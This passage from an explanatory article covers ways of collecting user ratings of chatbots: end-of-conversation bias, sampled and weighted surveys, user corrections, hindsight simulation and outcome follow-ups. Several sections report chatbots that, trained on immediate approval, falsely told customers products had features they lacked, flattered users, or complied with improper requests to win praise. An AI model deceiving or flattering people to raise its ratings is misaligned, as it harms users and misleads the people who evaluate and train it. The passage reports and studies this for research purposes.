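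Kuaishou's question comes closest to momentary value, and Li and colleagues justify it by the theory of experienced utility. Users can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Because answers are so rare, a small separate network learns from them while the main ranking model continues to learn from clicks, viewing and other behaviour. An additional training loss carries the small network's preferences over to the main model:

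L = −log σ(β[log(π(x⁺)/π_q(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻)/π_q(x⁻))])

Here x⁺ is a video that got a better answer than x⁻, π is the main model's score, π_q is the small network's score, σ is the function that turns a number into a probability, and β is 0.1. The loss pushes the main model to rank x⁺ above x⁻, most strongly where the main model separates the two videos less clearly than the small network does.

Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service, using 5.1 percent of traffic. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 percent in one part and 0.5 percent in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent. Seven-day retention rose by only about 0.04 percent. Viewing times also rose, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of sustained value to users. But a week is too short to show that, and videos that users merely tolerate also lengthen viewing time.

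### When any video may be the last

Unlike a chatbot conversation, a session on a video feed ends without a goodbye from the user or a closing message from the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a full-screen video plays as soon as the user opens the app. She scrolls to get the next video and can leave after any of them. The server sends about 10 to 20 of the highest-ranked videos at a time, so unless the app reorders them on the phone, the platform sets their order before she reacts to the first.

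The invented formula from the chatbot example, R = 0.4M + 0.3P + 0.3E, illustrates the incentive. Suppose that a session has fifty videos, that the chance of a return rises with R, and that the system can't tell when the user will stop. Improving an ordinary video by one point adds 0.4/50, or 0.008, through the average. Each video has on average a one-in-fifty chance of being the last, so the improvement adds another 0.3/50, or 0.006, through the ending. The weight on the ending thus rewards making every video a little better. Improving the session's best video by one point adds about 0.31, some 22 times as much, because that video also sets the peak. A feed that can't predict when people leave therefore has more to gain from one standout video than from a good ending.

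Some departures are predictable, for example after several skips in a row or near a user's usual bedtime. If the chance of leaving after the next video is 20 percent, a one-point improvement to that video adds 0.068, nearly five times the ordinary gain. But a better video may also persuade the user to stay, so that it is no longer the last one. Because parts of the ranking function reward watching, the feed may gain more by postponing the ending than by improving it. A chatbot trained on ratings can close well without prolonging the conversation.

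The user's control over stopping can also distort the training data. Suppose a man opens the app every day whatever it shows him, and stops watching when he reaches a dull video. A peak-end rule would credit that video with his return the next day. After enough sessions like his, the retention model could learn to favour videos that make people stop watching. One remedy is to give credit only for the difference from each user's usual behaviour. For a user who returns on 95 percent of days, the last video would get a credit of 0.05 instead of 1 when he returns, and −0.95 when he doesn't.

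## Asking for feedback during the interaction

A company can keep the ending from dominating a rating by collecting feedback before the conversation is over. Asking for a rating after every reply demands the most from users. The company can instead ask about one reply chosen at random, or interrupt once to ask how the session is going. The least demanding method is to ask nothing and look for corrections, rephrased requests and thanks in the user's messages.

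In the earlier example, conversation A had ten turns worth 6 each, and conversation B had nine turns worth 4 each and a last turn worth 9. Suppose users report each moment accurately and judge any longer stretch by the same invented formula, R = 0.4M + 0.3P + 0.3E.

| What the company asks | Questions | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How was this conversation?", at the end | 1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| "How was this reply?", after every reply | 10 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
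| "How was this reply?", after one random reply | 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 on average |
| "How is this session going?", after one random reply | 1 | 6.0 | 4.3 on average |

A comes out ahead of B on all three questions asked during the conversation, which is the right order if the goal is a good average experience. Answering a question about one random reply is much less work for the user than giving ten ratings, but the result is noisier. In one B conversation out of ten, the question falls on the last reply, which gets a 9 and makes B look better than A. The company should therefore average the answers over many conversations instead of using one answer as the label for a whole conversation. B's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the average over 100 B conversations has a standard error of 0.15.

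Asking about a random reply also spreads the incentive evenly across turns. Improving any one of the ten turns by a point raises the expected answer by 0.1, whereas the same improvement raised the conversation rating by 0.04 for a middle turn and 0.34 for the last turn.

The wording of the question also matters. If it is about the session, users have to sum up everything so far, so they can still give extra weight to the latest reply and the most intense one. In this example, such a question favours A mainly because it usually comes before B's good ending.

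Turn ratings can also undervalue a reply that leads to a better one later. In the earlier example of an ambiguous question, guessing gave the user one reply worth 7, while asking what she meant gave her replies worth 4 and then 9. The average is 7 for guessing and 6.5 for asking, although asking led to the better answer. A developer who trains only on turn ratings may therefore teach a chatbot not to ask clarifying questions, even when they would help the user succeed at the task.

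### Prompts in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" while people are working. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey records only the rating. Anthropic may then ask to see the transcript, but it says it can't train its models on the rating or on a transcript shared this way. The survey is therefore a way to monitor quality, not a training signal. Administrators at companies that use Claude Code can set how often the survey appears, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*.

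Kapa makes question-answering assistants for websites. Its *User satisfaction* says that each question has a 4 percent chance of triggering a survey with a scale of 1 to 5, after which the user gets no more surveys for 30 days. Quickchat AI's *Conversation Rating* describes a chatbot that asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after its second message, after 30 minutes of inactivity or when the user closes the chat.

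Ratings always requested after the second message would rank A above B, but they would miss everything that happens later. A system trained on them would also be rewarded for concentrating on its first two messages, just as one trained on end-of-conversation ratings is rewarded for concentrating on the last. A company that uses several triggers should record which one produced each rating, because a rating given when the user closes the chat covers the ending and one given after the second message usually doesn't.

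### When nobody knows how long the conversation will be

During a live conversation, a company doesn't know how many replies there will be, so it can't pick one of them at random. The easy solution is to ask for feedback after each reply with a fixed probability, as Kapa does at 4 percent and the Chai app does at 5 percent. Every reply then has the same chance of being rated, but longer conversations are more likely to include a request for feedback. With a 5 percent probability per reply, the chance of at least one request is 5 percent in a conversation with one reply, 40 percent in one with ten and 79 percent in one with thirty.

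Long conversations therefore count for more in the average. Suppose that half of a product's conversations have two replies worth 8 each and half have eighteen replies worth 4 each. The average conversation is worth 6.0, but the survey average will be 4.4, the value of the average reply. That is the right figure if the company wants to know how good a typical reply is. If it wants to know how good a typical conversation is, it can weight each answer by 1/T, where T is the number of replies in the conversation, counted after it ends. This brings the average back to 6.0.

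The weighting matters most when a company compares two versions of a chatbot. A version that only made pleasant conversations longer would get more answers from those conversations, which would raise the unweighted average even if no conversation had improved.

Limiting each conversation to one question creates another problem. The company can ask after reply t only if it hasn't asked already, so the chance is p(1 − p)^(t − 1), which shrinks with every reply. With p at 10 percent, the first reply in conversation B has a 10 percent chance of being rated and the tenth has a 3.9 percent chance. The average answer is then 4.3 instead of 4.5, because the survey now gives the ending too little weight. The weight that corrects for both the limit and the length is

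w = 1 / [T · p(1 − p)^(t − 1)]

An answer about the tenth reply then counts 2.6 times as much as one about the first. This ratio grows quickly as p increases, and a few late answers can swing the average.

Kapa's 30-day limit has a similar effect across users. Someone who asks 100 questions in a month will almost certainly get one survey, but would get four on average without the limit. Each of their questions is therefore about a quarter as likely to get a survey as a question from someone who asks only one. The limit spares frequent users from repeated surveys, but the company should account for it if its score is supposed to represent the average answer.

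No weighting can recover answers that users never give. Someone who reads the last reply and closes the window won't answer a question about it. If this happened in every B conversation, the average would be 4.0 and the good ending would have no effect on it.

The company could instead choose which reply to ask about after the conversation ends, when it knows the length. But the ending can then influence the user's rating, as it can whenever users rate a turn afterward. Outside annotators who read only as far as the chosen reply avoid this problem.

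### Which ratings tell systems apart

A rating method also has to detect when one system is better than another. The most direct comparison is a 2022 study by Smith and colleagues, though its chatbots are now long out of date. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three weaker variants: one with no minimum reply length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one with no training on conversations beyond a large collection of Reddit posts.

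Crowdworkers either rated one chatbot at a time or chose between two, and judged either single replies or whole conversations. The table shows how often each method favoured the full BlenderBot when workers were asked which partner they would prefer for a long conversation. A method that can't distinguish two chatbots would score about 50 percent.

| The weaker variant | Choosing between two replies | Choosing between two conversations | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation |
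|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Fewer parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Choosing between replies worked very well when one chatbot's replies made little sense in context, but it couldn't distinguish the large model from the small one. The conversation continues with whichever reply the worker picks, so it soon contains replies from both chatbots. This makes the method poorly suited to finding faults that build up over time, such as a chatbot repeating itself.

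Rating the whole conversation separated the chatbots better than rating each reply. This was true for all three pairs of chatbots and all three questions the workers answered, including how human and how interesting the chatbot was. Whole-conversation ratings did better even though the researchers had scored the reply ratings in the way that separated the chatbots best, by leaving out the first two replies and counting how many conversations were mostly good.

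Conversation ratings also gave more weight to later turns in that study, so a developer might have to choose between a sensitive measure and a balanced one. A sensitive measure can still rank two systems in the wrong order, as the conversation rating does in the example above, where it separates B from A by 1.2 points. The researchers considered conversation ratings less attractive because they varied more when the comparison was repeated over time. Averaging the two kinds of rating reached statistical significance slightly sooner than conversation ratings alone and much sooner than turn ratings alone, so there is a good case for collecting both.

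Siro and colleagues also found that ratings of individual replies don't fully account for the overall impression of a conversation. In their film conversations, the relevance and interest of three replies explained 58 percent of the variation in the overall impression, while four judgments about the whole conversation explained 83 percent. The gap probably overstates the advantage of judging the whole conversation, because workers gave those four judgments together with the overall impression, and the researchers had picked only three replies per conversation.

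People also differ in what satisfies them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 in their own Chinese-language conversations about planning recipes, gifts, trips and learning. The researchers wanted a language model to predict each rating, so that developers could compare new chatbots without collecting new ratings. They gave the model a summary of how the same person had rated replies in other kinds of task, including what separated that person's 3s from their 4s, and then adjusted its predictions to fit the person's usual spread of scores.

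The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the real ratings, compared with 0.13 for a language model that knew nothing about the person. Reusing a score from the person's own history reached 0.35, so the predictions may largely reflect how generously someone rates rather than which replies they like. A correlation of 0.37 is too weak to replace users' ratings, and the researchers present their benchmark only as a cheap first screening. Applying the adjustment separately to each new chatbot would also give them all nearly the same average score, because it forces the predictions into the same spread.

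### Reading the user's own messages

Users often criticise a reply without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS (a collection from a site where people compare chatbots). They looked for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the reply was wrong, saying how to fix it and asking for missing information. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

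A correction arrives right after the reply it concerns, so it shows which turn failed no matter how the conversation ends. In the spreadsheet conversation, the woman's complaints would probably have identified most of the nine bad replies. But the last reply in any conversation has no message after it, so this method also provides no information about the ending. Silence after a reply doesn't prove that the user was satisfied.

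Finding the feedback automatically is difficult. GPT‑4o mini found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model might do better, but people can also disagree about such messages. Liu and colleagues agreed fairly well with one another, with a kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a study of ChatGPT use, reports a kappa of only 0.13 when annotators judged the quality of interactions.

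In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers found that users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request, and some did so to encourage it to go further. Training a chatbot on praise would therefore sometimes reward it for complying with improper requests.

Training on the signal gave mixed results. The researchers trained two small open models to produce more replies like those users had praised and fewer like those they had complained about. Mistral‑7B, which started with very low scores, improved. Vicuna‑7B hardly changed on a set of short questions and got worse on WildBench, a harder set, where its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS data. The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies using the user's complaint. Models trained on these rewrites usually did better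 on the short questions than models trained on rewrites made without the complaint, but worse on WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem is how researchers evaluate the results. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Then they asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the answers, with and without feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 percent without it, while the smaller model fixed 77.9 percent with feedback and 42.7 percent without it.

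However, when a stronger model judged the larger model's two versions, it chose the one written without feedback in 38 percent of cases and the one written with feedback in 27 percent, with ties in the rest. Even when only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55 percent of the time.

That is good evidence that a user's complaint contains information a model can't easily work out. It also casts doubt on some of the earlier negative results, since Liu and colleagues used a reward model and GPT‑4 to score theirs. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not retrain those models, so it is unclear how much of the disappointing result was due to the scoring. Their test on real complaints is weaker than the one on planted errors. It counted a reply as fixed if it addressed the complaint, which favours the version that had seen the complaint, and its verdicts agreed poorly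 with a human check (a kappa of 0.24).

They also found that only 48 percent of real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. A developer who treats every such message as a failure would train the chatbot to apply one person's tastes to everyone.

### What asking costs

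The blog post *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code* criticizes the survey for appearing "mid-flow" and explains how to turn it off. One complaint doesn't show how many people mind, but those who turn a survey off no longer contribute ratings. People who have to rate every reply may get tired and click the same score each time. A developer can spot this by checking whether a user's ratings stop varying as the conversation goes on.

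Asking for ratings can also change the conversation. A user who has just given nine replies a 4 may notice how badly things are going and leave, or may feel awkward about giving the whole conversation a 7. To measure this, the company can withhold the prompts from a random group of users and compare how long both groups stay, how often they return and how they rate the conversation at the end.

Asking for feedback after only a sample of replies reduces the burden on users but yields very few answers. If users responded at the 2 percent rate of Google's recommender surveys, a company that asked after 4 percent of replies would collect 280 answers from 350,000 replies.

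All these methods depend on the user's judgment at the time. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and in ten replies it praises the idea and never mentions the risk. He enjoys each reply and would rate it 8. The average of his turn ratings, his expected rating of a random turn, and his rating of the whole conversation are then all 8. He has no reason to correct the chatbot, so his messages contain no complaint either. Asking during the conversation changes how his judgments are combined, but he still makes them all before he knows what happens to his money.

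## Asking for ratings after the consequences have been simulated

The man with the restaurant plan would probably rate the chatbot lower if he first read a realistic account of his next two years, in which the restaurant closes and he loses his savings. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train chatbots on judgments collected in roughly this way. After a conversation, an AI model simulates what the user would do next and what would result, and the rater sees this before judging the conversation.

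Their reason is that a rating at the end of an advice conversation is largely a forecast. The man hasn't invested anything yet, so his rating of 8 mostly reflects how he expects the investment to go, and much of that expectation comes from the chatbot. The chatbot can get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making him more hopeful about bad advice. Liang and colleagues call the second route manipulation of the rater's beliefs or emotions, and expect it to produce the sycophancy and deception that other researchers have found in models trained on approval.

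### What each kind of rating rewards

Let the conversation end at time T, after which the user acts on what she heard. If rₜ is how good things are for her at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, the true benefit of the conversation is

U = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], summed over every step after T

A rating given at time T can't measure U, because the steps that U sums over haven't happened yet. It measures what Liang and colleagues call foresight value, a similar sum over the next N steps, but averaged over the futures that the user imagines. The chatbot's replies influence what she imagines, so training on foresight value optimises the benefit she expects. Her expected benefit can rise because the real benefit rises or because she overestimates it more.

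A rating given N steps later reports hindsight value, which is a sum over events that have happened. Training on it optimises the real benefit over those steps and misses only what comes afterward. Suppose a rater compares two histories whose true benefits differ by D. Liang and colleagues show that the probability that she prefers the first lies within

σ(β(D ± γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)))

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest values a single step can have, β measures how reliably she picks the better history, and σ gives a probability, as before. Suppose steps range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9. If she rates at the end of the conversation (N = 0), the error can reach 18. No two conversations could differ by more than that, so the formula guarantees nothing. The maximum error falls to 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50.

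The result rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| All the benefit comes after the conversation | A companion app or a game |
| The chatbot affects events only through what the user decides to do | An assistant that sends messages or makes bookings itself |
| The rater adds up everything that has happened so far accurately | Anyone who judges by the peak and the end |
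| Each step has a best and a worst possible value | Rarely a problem |
| The rater picks the better history more often as the difference grows, and errs only at random | Raters who consistently favour a friendly tone |

The formula also limits only the error from stopping too early, and has no term for a simulation that gets events wrong. Liang and colleagues nevertheless claim that the result holds when the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world. The best argument for this is that the chatbot gains nothing by raising the user's hopes. A rosy claim may persuade her to go ahead, but it doesn't change what the simulator shows her afterward.

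An invented example shows how accurate the simulator has to be. Investing in the restaurant is worth 9 to the man if it does well and 1 if it fails, while leaving the money in the bank is worth 6. Investing is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 62.5 percent, and the true chance is 40 percent. After ten enthusiastic replies he puts it at 95 percent, so investing looks worth 8.6 to him. If the simulator puts the chance at 55 percent, it is too optimistic, but the outcomes it simulates for investing average 5.4, so the cautious advice still scores higher. At 80 percent, they average 7.4, and the bad advice scores higher.

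The missing term accounts for errors in the simulator. If the simulator misjudges each step by up to ε, the comparison between two conversations can be off by a further 2εγ(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), or about 18ε in a long simulation with γ at 0.9. Errors that are the same after both conversations cancel out, so only errors that favour one piece of advice over another distort the comparison.

### One customer, two stores

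Liang and colleagues illustrate the method with a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. The store has three, at $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, and none is 8K. The customer sees only the prices, while the chatbot also sees the specifications. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the first and third models had 8K resolution, and the customer bought the cheaper of the two. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight said that none of the three had 8K resolution, and the customer bought nothing.

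During training, a simulated customer compares the service at two such stores. If she compares them straight after shopping, she has a bargain from one store and nothing from the other, so she will probably prefer the store that misled her. Training then makes the false claim more likely. With hindsight, she first learns that her new television has only 4K resolution, and then compares the stores. She prefers the honest store, and training makes the honest answer more likely. Both schemes use the same conversations and differ only in when she compares the stores.

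To measure true benefit, the researchers give each customer a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores 1, unless the customer also cares about price, in which case the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid. A customer who cares about price and pays $1,860 when a suitable television was available for $1,438 scores 0.77.

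### The simulated experiments

The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and judged the service. This produced 11,000 comparisons for each assistant, 10,000 of them used for training. The researchers trained each assistant in two ways, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of the direct preference training described earlier. Under partial hindsight, the customer learned limited facts, such as whether her purchase had the feature she needed. Under full hindsight, she learned everything about the outcome.

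The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled so that −1 is the lowest possible rating and 1 the highest.

| What the training used | Satisfaction, PPO | Utility, PPO | Satisfaction, DPO | Utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

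A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. Since the worst possible utility is −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they had asked for. Satisfaction ranks the three kinds of training in the reverse order of utility, so a developer who chose by ratings would have picked the worst chatbot. A utility of 0.18 is better than it looks because customers whom no product suits can't score above 0.

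Training on immediate feedback also hurt performance outside shopping. The researchers tested whether Llama-3-8B could tell if an answer contained made-up material. On question answering, the original model was right 57 percent of the time, the version trained on immediate feedback 50 percent, and the hindsight version 58 percent, although both trained versions had seen only shopping conversations in that training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied the same immediate-feedback models and concluded that this kind of training systematically increases indifference to truth. That supports the diagnosis but isn't an independent replication.

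In the final version, published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that hindsight also did better in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. These settings closely resemble the marketplace. Each option has eight attributes that the description marks as present, absent or unspecified, so the consequence of a choice depends largely on which attributes the option has, and is much easier to predict than what happens to a man's savings.

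### What people said before and after

The study with human participants used Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned each of them one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two chatbots. Participants could ask about the price or the feature they needed, and got replies that the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

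| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots are almost identical. A company that asked only at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, even with far more participants. Users who rated the hindsight chatbot higher also tended to have done better (p = 0.0005), but there was no significant link between ratings and outcomes for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). An immediate rating may therefore be reasonably informative about a truthful chatbot but not very informative about a misleading one, and the company can't tell from the rating which kind it has.

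The difference in second ratings is more than one point, with a reported p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸. That p-value matches a test that treats all 200 participants as independent, but they read ready-made replies to only ten scenarios, so the true uncertainty is larger. The same applies to the finding that hindsight training cut the rate of false claims from 80 percent to zero, which also rests on ten scenarios. Participants also didn't spend money or live with the product, but only read one more piece of information before rating again.

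### Whether the simulated story has its own ending

Seeing the consequences gives the rater better information, but she still has to turn a remembered sequence into one score. The theory assumes she does this accurately, which the peak-end rule contradicts, and Liang and colleagues don't test the assumption. Their simulations only reveal a fact about a purchase, which always comes last, so there is no series of events to reorder. When the measure is success at the task, giving that fact extra weight is justified. Part of the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 might still come from giving the latest information too much weight, but the experiment can't separate this from a fair correction.

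A longer simulation leaves more room for bias in the rating. Suppose the simulator covers four quarters of the man's life after each of two pieces of advice, and each quarter is scored from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. After cautious advice, every quarter scores 5. After bold advice, the quarters score 3, 3, 3 and 8. The cautious advice has the higher average, 5 against 4.25. But a rater who follows the earlier invented formula, R = 0.4M + 0.3P + 0.3E, gives the bold advice 6.5 and the cautious advice 5. If the simulation stops one quarter earlier, the bold advice gets 3. If it runs one quarter longer and that quarter scores 3, the bold advice gets 4.9. The choice of stopping point can therefore determine which advice gets the higher rating.

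Running the simulation for longer doesn't reliably fix this. Under the invented formula, the rating differs from the average by

R − M = 0.3(P − M) + 0.3(E − M)

and nothing in that difference has to shrink as N grows, unlike the error in the theorem. A simulator that likes to finish on a hopeful note would add a good ending to every piece of advice, including the bad advice. The chatbot's own goodbye should matter less, since it no longer comes last, but the rater still remembers it.

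To test whether the timing of a setback affects ratings, a developer could have two groups read the same conversation and the same simulated events, with the setback early for one group and late for the other, and then rate the conversation. The hindsight ratings of the better chatbot had a standard deviation of 1.1, so detecting a difference of 0.4 points would take about 120 people in each group. If the timing matters, the developer could ask raters to score each simulated event separately and average the scores for them, or replace the story with a short list of results, such as how much money is left after two years.

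### When the simulator is wrong

Hindsight simulation removes the reward for raising false hopes, but it can't correct a mistake that the chatbot and the simulator share. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a woman claiming compensation that the limit was two years. If the simulator makes the same mistake, it will show her claim succeeding after eighteen months, she will give a high rating, and training will reinforce the error.

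An overconfident simulator causes a different problem. If it always showed the most likely outcome, it would show success every time for advice that ends in disaster three times in ten, and raters would never see the risk. Simulating many outcomes for the same advice, in realistic proportions, would fix this but take more computing.

A chatbot can still hide information from raters who see only some of the consequences. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her that the only one cost $950, when another cost $770. She bought the $950 model, for a utility of 0.81. Partial hindsight would have confirmed that the racks adjusted but not revealed the cheaper machine, so she would have had no reason to complain. A developer can reduce this problem by also simulating what would have happened under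 the alternatives. The simulator should use the facts rather than the chatbot's account of them, or the chatbot could learn to mislead the simulator instead of the customer.

The evidence that a weak simulator is enough comes from one comparison. With PPO, utility was 0.12 when the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model generated the outcomes, 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model did, and −0.71 with immediate feedback. That is encouraging, but the description of the method is inconsistent. The 2025 version of the paper says in one place that an AI model simulates the outcomes, and in another that the system supplies "ground truth information about the outcome". The researchers later attributed the simulation to the larger model and reported the same scores for partial hindsight. If customers received the true specifications, those scores show the value of accurate hindsight more than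 that of simulated hindsight.

The simulated customer also needs checking. The researchers compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched in all ten, though that result is also compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent. Predicting ratings and behaving realistically can also conflict. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that a simulator trained only to track users' ratings was the best of several versions at imitating users' feedback and the least realistic in conversation. For hindsight, a developer needs realistic behaviour as well, because the consequences depend on what the user would do next.

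*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user can look reasonable and still lack the information needed to reproduce what that user does. Its remedy is to run the simulation and compare it with the real conversation. The same kind of check would also suit simulated consequences, but it requires a record of what happened to real users after they took the advice. The paper calls its corrections "hindsight feedback", but they are different from RLHS. So is the method in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which rewrites the original instruction in light of feedback.

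## Waiting for the real outcome

A simulator can only predict what happens after a conversation, but some users return to the chat and report it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines such reports, along with users' ratings, in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that could undermine a person's judgment because Claude confirmed a dubious belief, ruled on who was right or wrong, or scripted a personal decision. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed from one week in December 2025.

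The ratings come from a different sample, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. This sample contains 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8 percent of them got a thumbs-up. Another Claude model graded each one for its potential to undermine the user's judgment. Those graded moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the problem involved beliefs, value judgments or actions.

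In a few conversations, the user seemed to have acted already. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it. According to Anthropic's summary, people rated conversations favourably in the moment but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the output. That was true of value judgments and actions, but people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated their conversations above average.

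The low ratings are weaker evidence for waiting than they look. The researchers told the classifier to count an action only if the user regretted it and blamed the chatbot, so the definition almost guarantees a low rating. The exception, users who still believe in a conspiracy, is more informative. They won't lower their ratings however long the company waits, because they haven't found out that they were wrong.

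Timing could explain part of the high approval. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, while conversations that could undermine judgment also became more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the ratings come from a period with 75 percent approval and 2 percent of conversations flagged, and half from one with 83 percent approval and 6 percent flagged. Flagged conversations would then average 81 percent approval against 79 percent overall, even if the problem had no effect on users' ratings. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, but they used a single baseline for the whole period.

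They also tested whether a reward model would favour such replies. They wrote 3,600 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, kept the 360 that worked best, and sampled 32 replies to each. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of bad ones, so the reward model neither amplified nor removed the preference in the thumbs data. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings alone might behave differently.

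One example from the test shows why the outcome matters. An exhausted user who had a deadline and hadn't eaten asked the chatbot to decide for them. A reply ordering them to stop and eat scored 0.84, while one that gave the same advice but left them the choice scored −0.14. The researchers counted the first reply as undermining the user's judgment, but it's hard to see what harm it would have done.

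### Following people for weeks

The simplest way to learn what effect advice had is to ask people later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Participants reported their mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95 percent of them answered.

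Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Right after the conversation, their well-being was 0.09 lower than the control group's on the study's combined score. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A company that measured only the immediate effect would have concluded that its chatbot should steer people from their problems towards their hobbies.

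Everyone in the trial talked to the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that talking to it was useless. It shows how misleading a follow-up survey can be without a control group. People who had followed the advice rated its value about a point higher on a 5-point scale than people who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. Both were equally true in the hobby group, where 59.5 percent also reported following advice. Following any advice may be good for people, or people who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Following advice also isn't a sign that the advice was good. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more.

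A single conversation sometimes has a lasting effect. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that distress among people who had one session with a specialised chatbot was 9.8 points lower a month later. It also fell by 7.3 points in the control group, so the chatbot accounts for about 2.6 points of the improvement. That comparison covers only the 173 people who answered after a month.

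Repeated use can have effects that a single conversation doesn't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. A single conversation made no such difference, although the researchers hadn't randomized people between the one-off and month-long studies. Chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user improved people's mood at first, so ratings from the first week would have favoured them, but the effect faded with repetition and brought no lasting benefit.

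### Professors and the next course

Universities have relied for decades on students' evaluations of their teachers, and the United States Air Force Academy had the records to check these evaluations against later results. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses data on 10,534 of its students. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires them all to take later courses that build on introductory calculus. Students can't choose an easy professor or avoid the next course after a bad one, so neither selection nor drop-out distorts the comparison much.

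Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' marks in calculus and in later courses. Professors with better evaluations tended to raise marks in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but lower them in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations. Students of less experienced professors did better on the calculus exam, while students of more experienced professors did better in later courses. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so Carrell and West suggest that some taught closely to it while others taught a deeper understanding.

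The calculus exam was an objective test with shared grading, yet it was misleading in the same direction as the evaluations. A developer who replaces ratings with an objective measure still has to check whether it is taken too early. These results call for some caution, though, because a professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation, and the negative link between the two kinds of teaching effect was not significant in the main model. In the 2008 working paper, which covers more subjects, the evaluations were merely poor predictors of later achievement.

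### Measuring what happened

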